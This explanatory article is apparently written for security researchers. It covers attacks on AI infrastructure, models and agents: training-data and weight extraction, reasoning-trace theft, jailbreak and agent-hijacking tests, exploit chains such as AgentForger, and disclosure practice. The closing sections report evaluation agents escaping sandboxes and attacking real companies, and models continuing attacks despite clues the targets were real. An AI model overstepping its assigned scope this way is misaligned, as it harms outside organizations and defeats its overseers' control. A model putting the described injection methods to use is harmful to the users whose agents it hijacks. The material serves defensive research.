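The attacker generally needs network access to either a data processing unit (a chip that helps run a data center and can have access to a server's memory) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer that lets staff manage a server remotely). Certain security settings also have to be off.

An attacker who meets these demanding conditions is already deep inside the data center and could probably steal data or shut machines down. Still, Lava's scan found management interfaces open to the whole internet. A subtly altered model could also do harm for much longer than a server that stops working.

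NVIDIA replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. If so, operators need to hear about the finding most, since NVIDIA cannot change the settings in their data centers.

Eclypsium also says that the problem is not unique to NVIDIA. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and CISA, and that two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings. Outside review is especially useful here because few people have the equipment to repeat the test.

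University researchers have attacked GPU memory with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads the same memory cells so often that electrical charge leaks and changes the values in neighboring cells. Earlier work had used Rowhammer to make AI models less accurate. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that a team from UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech used it to take control of the whole machine. The team demonstrated this on two NVIDIA cards, the RTX 3060 and the A6000, and nobody had reported such an attack outside a laboratory.

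Hardware flaws are hard to repair because the cause is physical. NVIDIA had advised users to turn on error-correcting memory, which reduces performance by about 10%, but this only slows the newer attack. A setting that restricts which memory a device can reach can also help. Until there are better chips, operators have to choose among partial measures. Researchers who study such flaws need their own machines, because testing on a rented one could corrupt another customer's data.

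### Is infrastructure the bigger worry?

Hillai Ben Sasson and Dan Segev, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, think security teams worry too much about prompt injection. Dark Reading's *Lessons From AI Hacking* (2026) reports that the pair spent two years attacking AI infrastructure and compromised nearly every major platform they targeted. Segev advises concentrating on the systems that train, run and host AI.

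TechTarget reports that Wiz researchers gained access to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP and could reach sensitive customer data at all three. A flaw in a shared platform can expose thousands of customers at once, whereas a prompt injection usually exposes only the data one agent is allowed to access.

Infrastructure flaws are often familiar and fixable. In TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, Check Point Research describes two vulnerabilities in LiteLLM, one of which let a user with minimal privileges reach administrative functions. The researchers called this a "well understood class" of error, and version 1.83.9 fixed both vulnerabilities.

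Ben Sasson and Segev set out to attack infrastructure, so it is no surprise that they found flaws there. Their success shows that such flaws are common and serious, but they did not compare them with prompt injection, so it does not show that prompt injection is less common or serious.

Catalog counts don't settle the question either. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* attributes 1,624 CVE identifiers to machine learning frameworks and only 363 to agents, but frameworks are older, and if vendors follow NVIDIA's view that a model's behavior seldom warrants an identifier, many successful prompt injections will never be cataloged.

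Wiz, which also sells protection for cloud infrastructure, says in *AI Security* that most real risk is in "the plumbing", such as excessive permissions, public notebooks, weak authentication and badly configured storage. Many of these are mistakes by the people who run the software, so a vulnerability report to its developers may not correct them. Wiz takes prompt injection more seriously in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which warns that agents that act on outside input are open to it.

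Segev is probably right that companies should fix the servers first. A company can install an update or require a login today and check that it worked, but it has no comparable remedy for prompt injection. That is no reason to worry less about the agents. In the NemoClaw case, a bad network setting let the attacker in, but hidden instructions to the model caused the worst damage. Even with that setting corrected, the same agent could still come across hidden instructions in an email.

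## How are flaws found in models and agents?

A researcher can read an inference server's code, but she would learn very little from a model's weights even if the vendor let her see them, so she has to send the model inputs and study its outputs. She tests differently for each thing an attacker might want: secrets that the model or its vendor holds, control over the instructions that the model follows, or use of an agent's powers, such as access to a mailbox.

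### Secrets in the training data

A model can memorize parts of its training data, and some of that text may be private. Extracting private text is a breach of confidentiality. To demonstrate such a breach, a researcher has to show that the text came from the training data and that somebody had a reason to keep it private. A model that recites a famous poem has revealed nothing private, and if it prints a stranger's phone number, it may have made the number up.

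*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how to establish that text came from a model's training data. By the usual tests, gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, seemed to have memorized almost nothing. The researchers then found an unusual request that made it stop writing like a chatbot and produce text like that of ordinary web pages, which contained training data 150 times as often as its normal output. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

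OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers checked for memorized passages against nine terabytes of web text merged from several public collections. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched this text exactly. They based that threshold on news articles written after the collection was made. Apart from direct quotations, no accidental match was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure. The test misses any memorized text that isn't in the collection, so the true number of leaked passages was probably higher.

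The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing. When 404 Media tried the published request, ChatGPT refused it. But a reporter for The Decoder still got results from the same model through Microsoft's cloud service, and Mondaq published an account of a test that December in which the exploit still sometimes worked on ChatGPT. OpenAI had made one way of extracting the data harder, but the model still contained the memorized text, and another request might extract it.

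Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether four newer commercial models would reproduce whole books. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did it take a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes, after 258 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
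| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, after 5,179 attempts |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by safety. The novel is also an extreme case. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less.

Anyone can buy a Harry Potter novel, so this is more a copyright problem than a breach of confidentiality. It still matters for security because it shows that a vendor's safeguards may not stop a model from reproducing long passages it has memorized. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four vendors on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some systems.

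### Secrets in the weights

Someone can try to copy a commercial model by training another model to imitate its answers or by recovering its weights. Exact recovery is much harder, and until 2024 researchers had managed it only for small networks that worked quite differently from a chatbot.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of some commercial models. A language model gives a score to every token it could produce next. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers:

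scores = W × (internal numbers)

W is the last layer, a fixed table of weights. A model may have 32,000 possible tokens but only 4,096 internal numbers. The number of internal numbers is the model's width, which often correlates with its total size. For any prompt, the 32,000 token scores are then a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. If a researcher collects more than 4,096 lists of scores, she can calculate the extra ones from the others. She learns the width by counting the independent lists. With more algebra she can recover W itself, except for a transformation that she can't determine from outside.

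The researchers first tried the method on open models, whose widths are published. For five of the six, their estimate was within one dimension of the published width. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of the published 768, and then found that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

Commercial services did not show customers the full lists of scores, but some let customers raise or lower the chance of particular tokens and see the resulting probabilities. The researchers could work out the scores by using both features together.

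The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before attacking its models, and tested only the five it approved. They recovered the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the width, to protect the weights, and estimated the cost of recovering the layer itself. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. They agreed, and deleted the data from the attack.

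According to the researchers' web account, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea for the attack in 2020 but did not realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not vulnerable to this attack but might be to a variant. After 90 days Google changed its service, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited customers' ability to use the two features together, which makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the chance of particular tokens, so its models were not vulnerable.

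Researchers can still learn small facts about commercial models in this way. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out which number format several models use from 20 probabilities returned by a single request. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* was still proposing new defenses against the 2024 attack in July 2026. These methods fall far short of recovering a whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend theirs beyond the last layer, and left open whether exact theft is a greater threat to developers than imitation. Imitation looks like the greater threat for now, since a competitor needs only a model's answers to do it.

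### Hidden reasoning

Imitation works better if the competitor can also see how the model reached its answers. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their vendors hide most of that text from customers. To avoid storing the hidden text, the vendors send it to the customer's computer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted encrypted blocks of model reasoning outside the conversations they came from, even when another user sent them. The researchers used this flaw to recover the hidden text. The attack worked because the vendors had not tied each block to one user and one conversation, and it did not require breaking the encryption.

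A model asked for hidden text may invent some, so the researchers compared the length of the text they recovered with the number of reasoning tokens the vendor reported. The two figures were close for most of the 120 programming problems they tested. This is good evidence that the recovered text was genuine, but not proof, because only the vendors have the original.

This flaw also affected the vendors' customers. Programmers often publish logs of their work with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such logs and found at least one real sensitive item in the hidden reasoning of 328 of them (4.9%). Ordinary users' logs contained 62 access keys and 33 passwords. Some users had cleaned up the visible text before publishing but could not read the encrypted blocks.

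The researchers had to recover strangers' passwords to get these numbers. They worked in an isolated environment, had a model classify the results, and deleted the secrets after counting them. They could have demonstrated the flaw with their own test conversations. The count added evidence that real people were at risk, though a much smaller sample would probably have shown that too.

The vendors may have needed persuading. In May 2026 another researcher, Green, had told them that the blocks could be reused elsewhere, and Green says they did not accept that this had security implications. All of them acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues, who then found that their attack no longer worked.

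### Control over instructions

An assistant has to read an email to summarize it, so the email reaches the model in the same stream of text as the instructions from its developer and user. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies, rank these inputs by privilege. The developer's instructions should outrank the user's, which should outrank anything in a stranger's email. But nothing in current models enforces that ranking.

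Developers can't tell the model to ignore every request in an email. If a colleague writes to ask for a later meeting, the user may well want the assistant to move it. The same kind of sentence can be useful information in one message and an attack in another, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants.

A security violation occurs when a less privileged party gets the model to do something that a more privileged party has forbidden or never asked for. The user overrides the developer in a jailbreak, and a third party overrides the user in prompt injection.

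To test for jailbreaks, a researcher needs a list of things the model should refuse and, for a closed model, an account that the vendor doesn't ban during testing. Many vendors don't accept reports of jailbreaks, but some developers invite selected testers and give them far more access than the public gets. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards and models with some protections removed, let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that bans accounts.

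The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In some cases, harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation because OpenAI had configured it wrongly. OpenAI corrected the configuration, and in response to other findings it retrained the classifiers that detect harmful content. The institute's testers could find weaknesses that an outsider would probably miss, so their success rate would overstate the danger from outsiders. Towards the end of the testing, developing a universal attack triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

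### Measuring agent hijacking

Researchers call it agent hijacking when a prompt injection makes an agent take harmful actions. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured how often this happens.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions for a malicious one. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious task.

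CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the suite and adding more dangerous tasks. In these, an attacker tries to make the agent download and run an unknown program, hand over all the user's cloud files, or send a personalized phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet. CAISI often got the agent to carry out all three kinds of task.

The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting these attacks. The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the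 other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

The model is old now, so neither percentage is a fair estimate for a current agent. But the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about any score from a fixed set of attacks. If a vendor reports that its agent resists 95% of known attacks, a researcher should ask whether anyone tried to devise new ones for that agent. Researchers also test defenses on production services less often than attacks, and less than half as often in the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed.

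Researchers who report only an average success rate can also hide how much attacks differ in likelihood and harm. CAISI looked separately at five malicious tasks, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. Getting the agent to run a malicious program worked often and could do great damage. Stealing a large amount of data worked less often, but a single success would be serious.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been close to 100%, so the agent probably resists some combinations of task and attack quite reliably. A researcher may learn more by trying another scenario than by repeating one that keeps failing.

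### Use of an agent's powers

A security violation occurs when an outsider gets to use the tools, accounts and permissions that an owner has given to an agent.

To test an agent, a researcher can list everything it can do. For each action, she works out who can trigger it and what safeguards restrict it, such as a login, a user approval prompt or a sandbox. She then tries to get past those safeguards using test accounts. Sometimes she needs a conventional vulnerability as well as a hijacked model.

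CAISI found such a combination in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI had given CAISI's testers early access, so they understood how the system worked before they attacked the released version in July 2025. They found two conventional vulnerabilities but at first thought that the product's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting either one. They later found that they could get around those protections by also hijacking the agent.

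With the complete chain, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's proof of concept worked about half the time. CAISI immediately reported the vulnerabilities to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day.

The conventional vulnerabilities probably account for the severity, since a hijacked agent can misuse its tools but doesn't normally give an attacker control of the underlying machine. The hijacking made those vulnerabilities usable by getting the attacker past protections that relied on AI. The hijacking is also the likelier reason the chain failed half the time, because conventional exploits tend to be more consistent. OpenAI's account, on which all of this is based, omits the technical details, so exactly what each part contributed is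 partly a guess.

If different people had tested the two halves, OpenAI might have received one report of two bugs with no apparent effect and a second report of yet another prompt injection, and neither would have looked urgent.

### AgentForger

In 2026 Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, found an attack chain in OpenAI's Workspace Agents that began with an old kind of web flaw. Businesses use these agents to automate routine work. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that they can run on a schedule, use connected applications and ask for approval when they need it. An employee creates an agent by describing it in ordinary language to an AI builder.

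Cross-site request forgery is a web flaw in which a link or web page makes a victim's browser send a request the victim never intended. The website accepts the request because the victim is logged in. The attacker usually gets a single action, such as a changed password. Zenity Labs discovered that a link to OpenAI's builder could contain instructions, which the builder carried out as soon as the page opened, without asking the user to confirm.

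For the attack that Zenity Labs named AgentForger to work, the victim had to click a link while logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents, and have already connected at least one application, such as email. The agent builder then created an agent with the victim's access to those applications. The agent ran on a schedule, received further instructions from the attacker by email and sent back the results. It kept running after the victim closed the page.

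The harm also depended on a second design mistake. The builder let the same instructions that created the agent turn off its approval requests. If the builder had required the user to change that setting by hand, the attacker might still have created an agent, but it would have had to ask the victim before sending any email.

Zenity Labs reported the attack on June 4, 2026, through Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's disclosure program. OpenAI accepted the report on June 5 and fixed the vulnerability on June 8. Zenity published the finding on July 23 in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). According to the announcement, OpenAI removed the part of the link that had carried the instructions.

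That stops the attack as Zenity Labs described it, but the announcement doesn't mention a change to the approval settings. If the builder still accepts instructions to turn approvals off, an attacker who found another way to deliver those instructions could do similar damage. A researcher checking this fix should test the approval settings as well as the link.

Zenity, which sells security products for agents, describes every organization that used Workspace Agents with connected applications as exposed. That is accurate but incomplete, because each attack also required an employee to click a link. The announcement reports no criminal use of these attacks.

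### The skills these chains demand

To find the whole attack chain in AgentForger, a researcher needs to understand logins and browser sessions, the model's behavior, and the product's own features. A web security specialist would recognize the forged request, but might rate it as minor without knowing what the agent builder could do with a paragraph of text. A prompt injection specialist might never examine how the link worked. Knowing the builder's features also matters. Its preview mode sounds harmless, but Zenity Labs found that it ran the new agent on the victim's real accounts.

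Few people have all this knowledge, so teams often bring together people with different expertise. CAISI's team included experts in cybersecurity and agent security, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute combined specialists in attacking models with specialists in biosecurity to test biological safeguards. The work on hidden reasoning needed people who could both spot a weakness in how vendors used encryption and extract text from a model.

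Researchers also need the patience to return to a finding that seems useless. The two vulnerabilities CAISI found looked serious only when the team reconsidered them alongside a different kind of attack. Recording each apparently harmless flaw and the protection that blocks it helps, because a later discovery may provide a way around that protection.

An independent researcher may find only part of an exploit chain and have no colleague who can find the rest. She can still report what she has if she says which protection stopped her and doesn't claim an effect she didn't achieve. The vendor's engineers know how the other protections work and may already have a report from someone else who got past them.

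## What should a proof of concept show, and where should it stop?

A vendor's engineers often first see a vulnerability in a researcher's demonstration. They may dismiss the problem as theoretical if the demonstration shows too little. But a researcher who goes too far may read strangers' messages or break a service to prove something the engineers would have believed without that evidence.

### Reach, effect and repetition

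A proof of concept should show that an attacker can reach the flaw, that exploiting it has the claimed effect, and that someone else can reproduce the result.

Whether an attacker can exploit a flaw depends on what access they have, which settings are on and what the victim does. The researcher should state which of these conditions the attack requires and demonstrate it under them. If she logs in as an administrator to save time, she shows only that an administrator can exploit the flaw.

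A researcher should claim only the effect she observed. If the server crashed, she has demonstrated a crash, even if she suspects that a more skilled attacker could take over the machine. When she tests an AI agent, an invoice that arrives in a second mailbox she controls is better evidence than the agent's statement that it sent one.

To reproduce the result, the engineers need the researcher's test files, the version and settings she used, and a description of the system before the attack. She can check her instructions by asking a colleague to follow them on a clean machine without hints. The colleague may discover that the demonstration depends on a setting she changed weeks ago and forgot.

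### The limits

Wherever possible, a researcher should use only her own accounts and machines, and data she has planted there. Planted data is also better evidence than real data, because she knows exactly where it came from.

The last step of the demonstration should be harmless, such as writing an empty file or sending a message to the researcher's own address. Once the engineers have seen a program she chose run on the server, they know that a harmful one could run there too.

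Nothing should keep running after the test. This is easy to get wrong with agents, because a test can leave behind a scheduled task or an instruction in the agent's saved memory. The researcher should list everything the test created, remove it, and tell the vendor about anything she couldn't remove.

If a test exposes other people's data, the researcher should stop at once and report it, without going back for a clearer screenshot. She can note the time and the request she sent, which should let the vendor work out from its own logs whose data it was. Her testing tools may have saved a copy automatically, so she should agree with the vendor on how to delete it.

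Suppose a company runs an inference server where customers submit documents and collect the results later. The server checks that a customer has logged in, but not that the results belong to that customer. A researcher could demonstrate this flaw in either of two ways:

| What she needs to show | Sufficient | Excessive |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can reach the flaw | From one ordinary account, she requests the results of a second account, which is also hers. | She requests results from thousands of accounts to see how many the server will hand over. |
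| It exposes private data | The results contain a made-up sentence that she put in the second account. | She reads strangers' documents, finds an access key in one and tries it. |
| Someone else can reproduce it | She repeats the test twice and describes how she set up both accounts. | She leaves a hidden account on the server so that she can show the flaw again later. |

The excessive proof of concept would show how many customers the flaw affects, which the company can count in its own database. Trying the access key would be worse, because it may open a system that belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, doesn't cover systems that a third party owns or runs, even those with an Anthropic web address.

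*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a borderline case. Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defense contractors and other large companies for files that websites publish to guide AI models. They found 120 files that named software packages or domains nobody had registered. An attacker could register one of those names and wait for agents to install whatever the attacker put there. The researchers registered a handful themselves and published packages that made any machine running them contact the researchers' server. The first machine did so within an hour.

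The researchers proved that the danger was real, which they could not have done by only counting unregistered names, but they did it by running their code on machines whose owners had not agreed to the test. They could have shown most of this by giving their own agent one of the files and letting it install a package from a private server. That test would not have shown whether agents at real companies do this, but a researcher who wants to find out could ask one of those companies for permission.

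### When the result varies

A researcher who reports how often an attack on a model worked should also say how precise that figure is. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible success rates. If the attack worked in a share p of n tries, the two ends of the range are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 successes in 20 tries, p is 0.5 and the formula becomes (0.596 ± 0.239) / 1.192, or about 30% to 70%.

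| Successes | Tries | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 200 | 400 | 50% | 45% to 55% |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many tries. Twenty tries are enough to show that an attack is a serious problem, but not to compare two settings. Suppose the attack works 10 times in 20 with an agent's default settings, and 5 times in 20 after the researcher turns on an extra warning. The range for the second result is 11% to 47%, which overlaps the range for the first a good deal, so she should not claim that the warning halved the risk.

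The formula also assumes independent tries, so she may learn less from ten tries on each of ten documents than from one try on each of a hundred. She should set the number of tries in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good will exaggerate the rate.

OpenAI reports that CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about 50% of the time but doesn't say how many attempts that figure is based on. If there were 20, the true rate could easily have been 35% or 65%.

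Besides the number of tries, a record of the test should include:

- the model's name and version, and the date;
- the version of the application around the model;
- the settings, including which tools the agent had and whether it needed approval to use them;
- the access route, such as the public website, a cloud provider or a special program for researchers;
- every failure, refusal and error, as well as the successes.

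The access route matters because the same model can have different safeguards in different places.

The Hacker News gives a good example of a detailed test description. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, attacked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The article lists four versions of the program and three models, and says that the researchers used a standard installation with one change, a mode in which the agent approves its own commands. Anyone repeating the test would need to know about that mode.

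### How a contest judges success

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. Its October 2026 rules define success more precisely than most disclosure policies do. The contest offered $40,000 for a successful attack on either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

An entry had to begin with something the contestant controlled and the agent would handle in an ordinary coding task, such as a web page or a code repository. It had to run code of the contestant's choosing outside the agent's sandbox and permissions. The agent kept its default settings, so a contestant couldn't turn off the permission prompts first. Contestants had three attempts of ten minutes each.

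The contest excluded jailbreaks that do not cross a security boundary and prompts that get a model to do something malicious. A prompt used in an entry was supposed to work regardless of which model the agent ran on. These rules favor flaws in the program around the model, which judges can check quickly. A researcher should still tell the vendor about a prompt injection that makes an agent leak a customer's email through tools it is allowed to use, even though the rules exclude it.

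Winners also had to hand over a working exploit and a written explanation. The explanation had to include the target's version, any conditions that affect success, the steps of the attack, the type of each weakness, and the vulnerable code with the contestant's comments. Entries without an explanation were disqualified, even if the exploit had worked on stage. Most of these requirements would improve an ordinary vulnerability report too.

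Pwn2Own's requirement for a working exploit is a poor guide to testing a live service. The contest's organizers supply the target and decide beforehand which secret an attack may retrieve, so a full takeover hurts nobody. On a company's live server, the same exploit would probably go well beyond what the company's disclosure policy allows.

The judges treat novelty separately from success. The Zero Day Initiative (2026) reported that attacks on LiteLLM and Codex in Berlin worked but relied on already known bugs. The contestants still received $8,000 and $10,000. Another team ran out of time with its exploit for NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, but that doesn't show the toolkit is safe.

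A single success doesn't show that an attack is reliable. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, so a vendor deciding how urgently to respond would want results from more attempts.

Bug bounty and disclosure programs usually define an adequate demonstration only loosely. The version of Anthropic's policy on HackerOne covers flaws such as SQL injection and misconfigurations, but generally excludes reports that a system doesn't follow best practices. So reporting a missing protective setting probably isn't enough, and the researcher should also show what its absence lets an attacker do.

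### Models that help build exploits

Researchers increasingly use AI models to find vulnerabilities and write the demonstrations. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that models often refuse requests from many defenders, because developers don't want to give criminals the same help.

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved researchers fewer restrictions. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for work such as reviewing code, finding vulnerabilities and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can help build and test exploits.

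The difference is large for the most sensitive work. OpenAI tested how often its models respond to requests for things like chains of exploits and ways around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused them. The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures whether a model responds, not whether the exploit works.

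Individuals can apply as well as organizations. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use and requires legal statements about the work. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes accounts harder to take over. This is sensible, because anyone who took over a Daybreak Red account could use a very capable assistant to do harm.

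Approval from OpenAI does not give a researcher permission to test anyone's system. Using the model also sends details of an unfixed vulnerability to OpenAI, so a researcher who has promised to keep those details private should check whether her agreement allows this.

Anthropic says outside partners must meet its requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This access is narrower than Daybreak's because it is for people testing the models themselves.

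A researcher still has to check whatever a model produces. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and OpenAI's staff confirmed them before reporting them to Google. Yet the model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports. OpenAI thinks it scored lower because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

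She also has to tell the model where to stop. In another of OpenAI's tests, models receive a copy of an open-source project and must produce the highest-impact exploits they can. That goal is reasonable on a private copy, but a model that pursued it on a company's live service would do what a researcher should avoid.

### Code that attacks the reviewer

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed that when a researcher asks an agent to examine a stranger's code, a prompt injection in that code can make the agent run malicious commands on the researcher's computer. Their demonstration worked against Claude Code and Codex despite the products' existing protections.

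The institute advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or access a security-critical system. It also warns against using such an agent's output for security decisions. It doesn't think asking a person to approve each command is enough, because people in a hurry tend to approve whatever appears.

Taken literally, this advice would rule out most vulnerability research with agents, since researchers mainly study code they have no reason to trust. Milanov and Khlaaf argue persuasively that the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions, but the damage a hijacked agent can do depends on what it can reach. If the agent runs on a disposable machine with no passwords, private files or network connection, the researcher may lose little more than that machine.

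Hostile code can still lead an isolated agent to wrong conclusions about what it found. If an agent reports that a suspicious library is safe, a researcher should check the reasons herself. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to isolate their agents and to have a separate review process check risky actions before they happen. The review adds protection, but it may be done by another model, which can also make mistakes.

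### Agents that attacked real organizations

In 2026, several developers learned that agents in their security tests had attacked organizations outside the tests. Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find secret text, called the flag, that the tester has hidden there.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and the company later found a fourth. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organizations in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. TechTrenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* adds that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May.

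OpenAI had a separate, larger incident in its own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July its agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. ComplexDiscovery points out that leaving an assigned task is a different problem from breaking out of a sandbox.

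### Isolation

In the Irregular tests, the prompts stated that Anthropic's models had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither had checked every connection before the tests began. Before each set of runs, a tester should try to connect to outside systems from inside the test environment, because a written assurance that it is isolated may be wrong.

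OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the sandbox could reach an internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in that service. So a tester has to examine every service an agent can reach and assume that one of them may fail.

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for testing very capable agents. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, testers should use temporary machines, block all network destinations not on a strict list, and send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway.

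Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests would be unrealistic in complete isolation, since real attackers have internet access. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte del* proposes starting with simulated networks and then moving to authorized destinations with decoy data. Testers would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations and human approval. That seems right, because the need for realism doesn't entitle anyone to attack third parties.

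### A list of targets

One of Irregular's exercises used a made-up company whose name matched a real web domain. Irregular says it checked for such overlaps when it designed the exercise but missed this one. Several models then attacked the real site. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Irregular now recommends rechecking domain names before each run, since somebody can register one at any time. Testers can also use domain endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so nobody can own a real site there.

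Irregular and Anthropic differ on what the models were told about their targets. Irregular says the instructions for this exercise gave the internal addresses of the model's target. Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. Both can be true, because telling an agent where its target is doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

A clear rule in the prompt might have helped. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But a rule in the prompt is not enough. Claude Mythos 5, given similar clues that the systems were real, kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The network should therefore also enforce the prompt's list of targets.

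Testers also can't count on an agent to notice its mistake. In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model had stopped once it realized that its target was real. When the company later reran that test from various points, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation, that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

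### Live monitoring

OpenAI had software that monitors a model's reasoning and raises an alarm, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the affected tests live either, and didn't discover its January incident until August.

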